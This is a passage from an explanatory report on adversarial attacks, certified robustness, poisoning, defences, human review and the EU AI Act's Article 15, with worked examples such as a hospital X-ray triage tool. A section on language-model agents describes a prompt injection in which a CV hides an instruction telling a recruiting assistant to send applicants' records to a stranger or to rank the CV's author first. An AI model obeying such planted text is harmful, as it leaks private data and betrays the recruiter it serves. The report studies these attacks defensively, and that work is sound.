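A white-box tester can search much faster by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each rate multiplied by the change to that value. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the tester therefore does the most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up where the rate is positive and down where it is negative.

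If all 3,072 rates are 0.02 in size, moving each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction raises the loss by about 1.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by about 0.035, roughly 55 times less. This explains why a model that performs well under noise can still fail under attack.

This calculation becomes less accurate as the change grows, so white-box attackers repeat it in small steps. If a step leads outside S(x), the attack moves the picture back to the nearest allowed version. Zhao notes that testers often repeat the search from several random starting points, because a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

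An attack test can only show that a system is weaker than its supplier claimed. If the search finds a wrong answer, the input is vulnerable. If it finds none, the model may be robust at that input, or the search may have missed a wrong answer. The measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than the true figure for the inputs tested, and more searching can only lower it. For one model that classifies larger photographs, Scionis and colleagues measured 20.3 percent with a standard set of attacks and 15.5 percent with a larger set they had put together themselves.

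They suggest using this fact to save work. A buyer can reject a new model without further testing if it does worse in a quick test than an established model did in a thorough one. This is reasonable as long as the buyer remembers that a better attack might later lower the established model's figure too.

The hospital found six errors in 500 images, a rate of 1.2 percent. Because of chance variation in a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 percent, even for the one alteration that the team used. The result is consistent with the supplier's claim of at most 2 percent but does not establish it, because the range extends above that limit.

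### Certificates and randomized smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no x′ in S(x) changes the model's answer. Suppose the X-ray tool scores an image 2.0 points higher for "urgent" than for "routine", and its developers can prove that this gap shrinks by at most 4.0 points for each unit of ℓ2 change. Then no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer.

Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks because exact checking takes too much computation. Many methods instead calculate a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain every output the model could give for inputs in S(x). If everything in the larger set leads to the same answer, the model must give that answer throughout S(x). If something in it leads to a different answer, the testers cannot tell whether the model is vulnerable or the larger set contains outputs that the model never produces. The true robust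 accuracy on a set of test inputs therefore lies between the share that the testers can certify as correct and the share that the model still answers correctly under their attacks.

Randomized smoothing is a way of certifying large models. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), it made certificates possible for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where earlier methods of other kinds had failed. The operator makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every value in each copy. The model classifies the copies, and the system returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise.

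*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter that answer, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

In this formula, pA is the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ninety percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. When the two probabilities add up to one, as they do here, the formula reduces to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) points out that testers can always use this shorter version, though the radius it gives can be slightly smaller.

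The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after an attack. Changing the input by a distance r moves the cloud by the same distance, but most of it still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the probability of the leading answer falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.32 leaves the leading answer with at least 74 percent. A change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50 percent, and another answer could then overtake it.

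The radius of 0.64 applies to one input and to the vote over noisy copies, so it gives no guarantee about the model used on its own. It also guarantees only that changes within that radius will not alter the answer, which may already be wrong, for example if the system has misread an X-ray. To describe a whole system, testers calculate the radius for many inputs and report how many the system answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

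Other kinds of change may lie outside the radius. The 2019 proof also shows that the class probabilities alone cannot justify a guarantee beyond this ℓ2 distance. For an X-ray with a million pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by a single step of 1/255 is a change of ℓ2 size 3.9, about six times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover this slight brightening, which is one of the simplest changes the clinic could make.

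Zhao notes that testers have to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound at about 99.9% confidence is roughly 0.87, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. Stronger noise does not necessarily increase the radius, because it also hides details that the model needs. If raising σ to 1 lowered pA to 0.7, the radius would be 0.52.

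### Why weak tests make a defence look strong

A correctly classified input counts as robust if the attack fails to find an allowed alteration that causes an error, so a poor attack makes a weak defence look strong. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 pictures correctly, but 80 of those 95 could be altered in allowed ways that would make it err. Its true robust accuracy is 15 percent. If the tester's attack finds such alterations for only 20 of the 80, the reported figure is 75 percent.

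Researchers have made this mistake many times, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* exposed it by breaking seven defences. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published guidance on how to avoid it. According to a summary by Scionis and colleagues, testing with only one size of change can make a failed attack look like real robustness, so testers should try several sizes and adapt the attack to the particular defence. Including very large changes also checks the test itself. If the attacker may replace every picture with plain grey, no model can do better than guessing, so a test that still reports high accuracy must be faulty. In 2025 researchers found the same problem with defences for language models, most of which failed against adaptive attacks.

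A good attack can give a misleading result if it is poorly coded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks instead of models. The group ran 102 attacks on nine networks and gave every attack the same maximum number of passes through the network. For each network, they combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve of robust accuracy against the size of the change to the input. They scored each attack by how close its curve came to the combined one, with 100 percent for a perfect match.

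APGD, a well-known attack, scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with one software library's code and 26 percent with another's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. They also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions. A company that tested its model with the second library could unknowingly report that the model is much more robust than it is.

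AttackBench's scores are relative to the best attack in its collection, so they cannot reveal a weakness that all 102 attacks missed. Members of the group also developed σ-zero, one of the four attacks that AttackBench ranks highest. Neither limitation casts doubt on the gap between the two libraries, because that comparison used the same attack on the same networks.

### What RobustBench reports

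RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four white-box and black-box attacks. Because the settings are fixed, developers cannot choose weak ones for their own model. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive attacks are valuable but time-consuming and cannot be standardised, so the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model it accepts. Developers could still tune a defence to AutoAttack, so *RobustBench* (2021), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive tests.

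In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 65.87 percent at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An undefended model classified 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. Four of the listed defences had a robust accuracy below 2 percent, and two of those had appeared at leading conferences.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 defended models in the benchmark. The table gives his figures for the most robust model under each limit. The last column shows the highest accuracy any undefended model has reached on unaltered pictures from the same collection. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

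| Collection and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best undefended model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The record on CIFAR-10 has risen by about nine points since late 2020. Even the best model fails on almost a quarter of the pictures when the attacker is allowed to make changes that are hard to see. These figures come from attack tests, so the true robust accuracy could be lower. The newest model in the benchmark dates from 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or only that researchers have turned to other problems.

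The defended models also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them, as Gilmer and colleagues found with many earlier defences. Most use adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points. For about half of the 186 models he used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but every ImageNet comparison was exact. He argues that papers on defences should always report this gap, since a buyer cannot otherwise see how much the defence reduces accuracy.

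### From the model to the system, and the time it takes to notice

An attack may succeed at a different rate against a whole system than against its model alone. Suppose altered images fool the X-ray model 40 percent of the time when testers feed them in directly, but the portal compresses every image, which undoes half of the successful alterations. The rate for the system is then 20 percent, at least until an attacker designs alterations that survive compression. A system can also be weaker than its model, as the hospital's archive shows. Testers should therefore report both rates, as some tests of road-sign recognition in cars do.

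How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, white-box access, and access that also includes the code, data, documents and internal test results. A black-box auditor may miss weaknesses that a white-box test would find. Only the widest access is likely to reveal a weakness such as the retraining route through the archive.

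Resilience needs a different measure, because the harm also depends on how long an attack lasts. If each decision is equally exposed, the number of extra errors is

decisions per day × added error rate × (days until detection + days for repair).

If an attack adds 10 percentage points to the error rate of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, the system makes 100 extra errors a day. If repair takes one day after detection, an attack detected after 2 days causes 300 extra errors, and one detected after 30 days causes 3,100.

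If detection takes 30 days, improving the model enough to halve the added error rate would still leave 1,550 extra errors. To reduce the total to 300 by improving the model alone, developers would have to cut the added error rate from 10 points to about 1. Robust accuracy has improved slowly on the public benchmarks, so faster detection may well be easier to achieve. If the operator can also switch to manual decisions as soon as it detects the attack, the attack causes no further errors during the day of repair, and the totals fall to 200 and 3,000.

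To detect an attack, somebody usually has to check decisions against the correct answers. Suppose the system normally errs 5 percent of the time and staff check 20 random decisions a day. In a normal week they find about 7 errors among 140 checks. During the attack they find about 21, which should be enough for them to notice a problem. But an attacker who adds only 1 percentage point would bring the weekly count to between 8 and 9, which staff could easily attribute to chance. If nobody noticed for 300 days, this smaller attack would cause about 3,000 extra errors, almost as many as the larger attack caused in a month.

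## Defences, recovery and when they are worth their cost

The hospital in the X-ray example can act against an attack before an image reaches the archive, while the supplier trains the model, when the model reads the image, and after somebody notices wrong answers. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, found that most published defences address evasion. The researchers consider a perfect defence impossible and think a defence should make an attack expensive enough to deter the attackers in the threat model.

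### Limits on who can submit inputs

An attacker who cannot send inputs cannot carry out an evasion attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends barriers such as registration with a credit card or a cryptographic key for each user. A barrier is useful if getting past it takes more effort or risk than attacking the model. Registration also lets the operator notice odd behaviour, such as a customer of a translation service who seems to live in France but sends text in many language pairs, none of them including French. That customer may be trying to copy the model.

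The operator can also return only the model's label and withhold the probabilities behind it. Brink and colleagues suggest this because most users don't need the probabilities. It slows attackers down but does not stop them. Vassilev and colleagues describe some black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from probabilities and others that need only the label. Frequent retraining also helps, because an attack designed for one version of the model may work less well on the next.

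Access limits do little to stop attacks by those who are entitled to send inputs, such as the outside clinic. They also fail if the identity check is weak. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes (computer-generated imitations of real people) to pass a government tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues think that registering users in person and then issuing them a cryptographic key would have been safer.

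### Signed and traceable data

A digital signature is a code, computed from a file with a secret key, that lets others check whether the file has changed. Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example together with its label. Checking the signatures before retraining would have exposed the X-rays that the hospital's employee had marked with white squares, as long as the employee could not use the signing key.

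To get round the signatures, an attacker would have to alter an image before anyone labels it, or corrupt the labelling itself. For example, a radiologist who writes a false report produces a false label with a valid signature. Either way, the attacker can affect only new data, so the hospital can go back to the older examples.

Data from the internet are harder to protect. Brink and colleagues point out that LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two large image datasets, are lists of web addresses with labels. When a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Signing the list would not reveal the change, so developers would have to sign or fingerprint the pictures themselves.

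Developers can also search the training data for poisoned examples. One early method leaves out any example that makes the model less accurate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. They also cite a proof that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data without assumptions about the attack. Without such assumptions, a training algorithm has no basis for treating a white square as a less legitimate sign of a routine case than a clear lung.

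Some methods guarantee that a small number of poisoned training examples cannot change an answer. In one, developers split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that an image is urgent. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so nine examples can switch at most nine votes, and "urgent" still wins by 26 to 24. This method would not have stopped the employee, whose 300 altered copies would probably have reached all 50 parts.

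### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers look for the parameters, written θ, that make the robust risk as small as possible:

min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over every x′ in S(x).

They cannot calculate the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by running a white-box attack on each image in a training batch to find a harmful alteration within S(x). Then they adjust the parameters so that the model is more likely to label the altered images correctly. They repeat this with the next batch, attacking the updated model. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks during training produce more resistant models.

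Raff and colleagues explain why defended models make more errors on unaltered inputs. Ordinary models use many weak correlations that help with prediction but that an attacker can manipulate. Robust models do without some of these correlations and so lose the accuracy they provided.

The size of the loss depends on the task. Bunzel found an average loss of 17.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, about twice the loss on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 loss fell to 14.0 points when he compared only models of exactly the same design. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, the average loss was only 3.5 points. Of all the defended models he could match to an undefended one, only two did better than their match on unaltered pictures, each by about 0.4 points.

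Changing the training method can considerably reduce the loss in performance on unaltered pictures. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares plain adversarial training with a modified version on two models that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a collection. The modified version scored 47.3 and 55.3 percent under attack, while losing less than 5 points on unaltered pictures. Plain training exceeded those scores only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points, and its best scores were 56.1 and 58.3 percent. A developer who can accept a loss of only 5 points would therefore get no protection from plain training but a good deal from the modified version.

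Adversarial training also takes more computation, because developers have to attack every image before the model learns from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) trained a model to recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. One pass through the training data took about 21 seconds with ordinary training and 329 seconds with adversarial training, about 16 times as long. Developers can save time by weakening the attack. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses three attack steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments.

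Raff and colleagues give a much higher figure, 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. The gap may arise partly because robust training tends to need larger models and datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 74 percent robust accuracy.

More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on these small pictures would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. They put human performance at about 90 percent, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The best score achieved by a model has barely risen since their estimate.

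Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change that developers include in it, and it does not prevent poisoning. If the altered X-rays used in training have false labels, the model will learn those labels too.

### Detecting suspicious inputs

A detector is designed to recognise an attacked input and withhold it from the model or send it to a person. One method, feature squeezing, makes a simplified copy of an image with fewer colours and smoother detail. The model classifies both versions, and the system flags the image if the results differ greatly. The simplification is meant to remove a small calculated change but leave the real content intact. Brink and colleagues caution that this kind of processing can also remove information the model needs.

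Detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Vassilev and colleagues report that two researchers got past ten detection methods, and that later work found detecting an attack to be as hard as building a model that resists it. This makes sense because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that fools both it and the model.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of legitimate inputs. It raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Detection is therefore more useful for choosing which cases to check than for rejecting inputs automatically.

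### Cross-checks from independent sources

One way to check a model's answer against other evidence is to let several models vote, so that an attacker has to fool most of them. But adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, which Vassilev and colleagues attribute partly to overlap in what different models learn. Suppose an attack fools each of two models 10 percent of the time. It would fool both 1 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but 6 percent of the time if the second model failed in 60 percent of the cases where the first did.

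A different kind of evidence is usually a stronger check. The hospital could compare the X-ray tool's answer with the patient's blood oxygen level, which a clinic cannot change by brightening an image. Raff and colleagues suggest a similar check for systems that recognise a speaker's voice. If the system accepts calls only from registered phone numbers, an attacker needs the right phone as well as a convincing imitation.

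A cross-check is only as reliable as its source. If the clinic that supplies the image also measures the oxygen level, one dishonest person controls both pieces of evidence. Even honest sources sometimes disagree, so the operator has to decide how to handle disagreements. If the hospital always moves a disputed image into the urgent group, a clinic can jump the queue by creating a disagreement.

### Limits on what a language-model agent may do

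Detection and cross-checks are especially important for language models because most defences against prompt injection have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Developers can also limit the damage by restricting what an agent (a language model that uses tools and takes actions) can do.

Suppose a recruiter's AI assistant reads CVs, looks up records of other applicants and sends email. An attacker could hide an instruction in a CV to send those records to a stranger. If the component that reads CVs has no access to the records or to email, it cannot send them, however the model responds to the instruction. Ordinary software has to enforce this restriction, because a written rule such as "never send private data" is just more text for the model, and an attacker could try to override it.

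These limits reduce the possible harm but don't make the model's answers correct. The hidden instruction could still make the assistant rank its author first, because ranking candidates is the assistant's task. The limits also make the assistant less useful, since a recruiter may want it to email candidates. Developers often compromise by asking a person to approve each risky action, which works only if that person checks properly.

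### Human review

People who review a machine's answers tend to accept them too readily, even when other evidence contradicts them, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

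The experiment resembles a targeted attack, in which the tool works well for months and then gives wrong answers on a few chosen cases. But the researchers invented the suggestions, and the error rate was much higher than a hospital would expect of a working tool. The figures therefore don't show how often reviewers would miss an attack in practice.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned 7 percent of initially correct evaluations. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). A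 hospital may therefore have good reason to show its staff the AI's advice, even though an attacker can exploit their trust in it.

Time pressure seems to make wrong advice more damaging. Rosbach and colleagues found that automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure but appeared more severe, because the experts moved further towards the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that reliance on AI rose under time pressure, although automation bias did not seem to be the main bias. The time pressure in both studies was artificial. A driver who has to take over from an automated car has far less time than any of these experts had.

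Reviewers who doubt an AI recommendation may still accept it. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. Explanations are not a dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that an explanation sometimes increases people's trust in a wrong answer, and that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

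Reviewers can also fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error. It is a particular danger with the X-ray tool, because a radiologist has no reason to look early at an image in the routine group.

The hospital could ask radiologists to record their judgement on a random sample of images before seeing the tool's answer. Software could then send every disagreement to a second radiologist, so that the first cannot just accept the tool's answer. This takes staff time, but it measures the tool's errors and makes the review more independent. None of these experiments involved an actual attacker, so it is uncertain how much this procedure would help against one.

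### Safe fallback

Once staff suspect an attack, they need another way to keep working. The hospital can switch off the tool and read images in the order they arrive, putting a patient first when a doctor phones to say the case is urgent. This is slower for some patients but doesn't depend on the model. It works only if the hospital still has enough radiologists, which it may not after years of relying on the tool.

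Somebody also has to decide in advance when to switch. Brink and colleagues describe monitors that stop a model when its behaviour differs too much from what its operator expects. A sensitive monitor limits the damage from a real attack, but it also lets an attacker stop the service by sending strange inputs. The hospital could reduce this risk by suspending the tool only for images from the suspicious source, and extending the suspension if errors continue.

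### Rollback and retraining

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, compare recovery to car repair. An inspector tests the model, diagnoses the fault, fixes or retrains it, and repeats the tests before the model returns to service. They add that a repaired model can break again, so inspection has to continue.

A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version. It is quick, and it works against poisoning if the earlier version predates the poisoned data. The hospital would need to keep old models, old data and a record of which data went into each version. A rollback is much less useful against evasion, because the earlier version probably has similar weaknesses.

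Before retraining, the developers have to find the poisoned examples, or the new model will learn the same backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a method that traces a known attack back to the training examples responsible. Retraining only part of the model may not be enough, since some backdoors survive when developers retrain the last few layers on clean data. Retraining the whole model on trusted data is safer but costs more.

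Systems that learn continuously from their users are especially hard to repair, because bad data can change them within hours. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, began producing racist messages in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day of its release. Raff and colleagues argue that someone should have reviewed the incoming data and each update before it went live.

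### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model for deciding whether to replace an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cn, and an error caused by an attack costs ca. The robust model is less accurate by an amount z. The two models are equally costly when

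cn(1 − p)(1 − A) + ca p = cn(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ca p(1 − A + z).

The left side is the expected cost per input with the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on honest inputs and fails on every attacked one. The right side is the cost with the robust model. Attacks have no special effect on it, but it errs more often on every kind of input. Collecting the terms in z gives

ca p A = z (cn(1 − p) + ca p),

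so the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

z = ca p A / (cn(1 − p) + ca p).

Suppose the ordinary model's accuracy, A, is 95 percent, 1 percent of inputs are attacks, and errors on attacked and ordinary inputs do equal harm. The largest acceptable loss, z, is then 0.95 percentage points. If an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm, z rises to about 48 points. The table gives z for other values, with A still at 95 percent.

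| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | Attacked error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 5% | 4.8 points | 32.8 points | 79.8 points |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 8.5 percentage points. If accuracy falls by that much and 1 percent of decisions are attacked, the ordinary model makes 595 errors in 10,000 decisions and the robust model makes 1,350. The robust model is therefore worse if all errors cost the same. But if an error costs $1 on an unattacked decision and $100 on an attacked one, the ordinary model's errors cost $10,495 and the robust model's cost about $2,690.

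The equation overstates the benefit of robust models because it assumes that they resist every attack. If a robust model answers only a share R of attacked inputs correctly, the break-even loss becomes ca p R / (cn(1 − p)). The ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison had an average robust accuracy of 47 percent, and undefended models of the same designs were about 82 percent accurate on unaltered pictures. If 1 percent of inputs were attacked, the 8.5-point loss would be justified under the original equation if an error on an attacked input cost about 12 times as much as an ordinary error, but with the measured robust accuracy it would have to cost about 18 times as much.

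The extra cost of training also matters. In the example with $1 and $100 errors, the robust model saves about $0.78 per decision, so if it costs $500,000 more to build, it pays for itself after about 640,000 decisions. A company that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need 21 months, and retraining every quarter would add to the cost before then. When both kinds of error cost the same, an 8.5-point loss outweighs the benefit, and the company would never recover its investment.

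Two of the later equations in the paper by Raff and colleagues contain mistakes, so it is safer to work from the first. The paper also states that robustness brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, but the first equation implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss rises with A, the ordinary model's accuracy.

### Whether most firms can do without robust models

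Raff and colleagues conclude that most firms do not currently need robust models, because other design choices can reduce the risk at lower cost. Suppose an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, and registration cuts the share of attacks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The table shows that the largest acceptable accuracy loss then falls from 8.7 points to 0.9, so a robust model that is 8.5 points less accurate is no longer worthwhile. Registration has drawbacks too, such as customers who give up, but these may be much smaller.

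They support the argument with eight cases, mostly from the ATLAS catalogue. They thought robust training was one of the few workable remedies for an antivirus program that customers could take apart at home to learn how to evade it. They also thought it should be part of the response when a face-recognition company exposed its code and training data. In the other cases, they thought ordinary safeguards, or none, would have been enough. Eight public cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

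The X-ray example supports their conclusion. If the tool sorts 300 images a day, the clinic's 20 altered images a month are about 0.2 percent of the total. A falsely urgent image does about the same harm whether or not someone caused it on purpose, so the hospital should give up no more than about 0.2 points of accuracy to stop the clinic. A robust model would not stop the employee.

The weakest part of the argument is the attack rate. Raff and colleagues assigned likelihoods to different kinds of attack by their own judgement, and rated most poisoning as close to zero. They sensibly recommend random audits, which can limit how large the attack rate might be. But if an auditor checks 1,000 decisions and finds no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. If an attacked error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, that rate would justify losing 22 points of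 accuracy. The auditor would have to check about 3,000 decisions and find no attacks to rule out a rate that justifies an 8.5-point loss, and would also have to be able to recognise an attack when looking at one.

The equation also treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to weakness. A working trick can spread quickly, so a firm that measured p at 0.1 percent last year may face 5 percent this year. A robust model might deter some attackers, in which case the equation underestimates its value, or those attackers might switch to another route, such as the archive. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest option as firms improve their ordinary security, and they advise firms to include robustness in their long-term plans.

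Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies that supply models to others. These exceptions cover much of banking and public benefits, as well as the supplier of the X-ray tool. The claim about most firms may therefore be true but offer little guidance in the sectors where attacks matter most. Even there, they recommend assessing the risk first and making only the most exposed models more robust.

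The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose each error costs the company $100, and an error caused by an attack also costs a customer $9,900. If the company counts only its own losses, both kinds of error cost the same, and it should accept less than 1 point of accuracy loss. If it includes the customer's losses, an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, and the company should accept up to 48 points. But counting everyone's losses does not always favour the robust model, because its extra ordinary errors also harm people. In a benefits system, they could mean wrongly refusing or accusing honest claimants.

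## What general laws and standards require

Safety law can make companies consider other people's losses as well as their own by making protection a condition of selling a product. The broadest such law for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which belong to categories that legislators considered a serious danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

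These duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. In the X-ray example, the supplier is the provider. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system, and has to follow the supplier's instructions.

### Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle.

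Paragraph 4 deals with accidents and requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can meet this duty partly with backup plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, providers must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs influence what it learns next.

Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It requires technical measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

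The most detailed legal analysis of these paragraphs is *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* by Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025). They conclude that the Act's "robustness" corresponds to what researchers call natural robustness, and that adversarial robustness falls under "cybersecurity". EU documents from 2019 and 2020 still treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, although one recital (an introductory paragraph giving reasons for the law) keeps the older usage. A supplier's statement that its product meets the Act's robustness requirement therefore does not cover resistance to attack.

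The division also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers accidental as well as deliberate threats. But a certificate under that Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 5 as requiring providers to assess the training data, pre-trained components, inputs and model separately, and then to combine the results. A benchmark such as RobustBench tests only the model. The combined results could still miss a weakness that arises between parts, such as the route from the hospital's archive into the next version of the model. Nolte and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that providers formally describe how the parts depend on each other.

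### How much resilience is "appropriate"

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Other articles require the provider to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not require complete protection.

They also note that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. On their reading, the X-ray supplier has a slightly stricter duty to prepare for a faulty scanner than for a dishonest clinic. They suggest this is because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. That explanation is weaker for data poisoning, since the supplier chooses the training data. No court has ruled on this reading, because the duties do not yet apply.

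Providers can also make a system look more robust through their choice of accuracy measure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays are urgent and the tool normally finds 45 of them. An attack makes it miss 20 of those 45. Overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but the share of urgent images that the tool finds falls from 90 to 50 percent. A provider could report only the first figure. Nolte and colleagues call for research into such "robustness hacking" and want standards to guide the choice of measure.

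Providers of general-purpose models, such as language models, must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity and carry out adversarial tests only if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They have no equivalent duty for accidental failures. A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model must still ensure that the whole system meets Article 15.

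### Which systems are high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment. Many medical devices meet these conditions. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists the relevant uses.

| System | Position under the Act | Article 15 applies from |
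|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs independent assessment | High-risk as a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | High-risk by use | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk by use | 2 December 2027 |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category | No date |
| Risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance | High-risk by use | 2 December 2027 |
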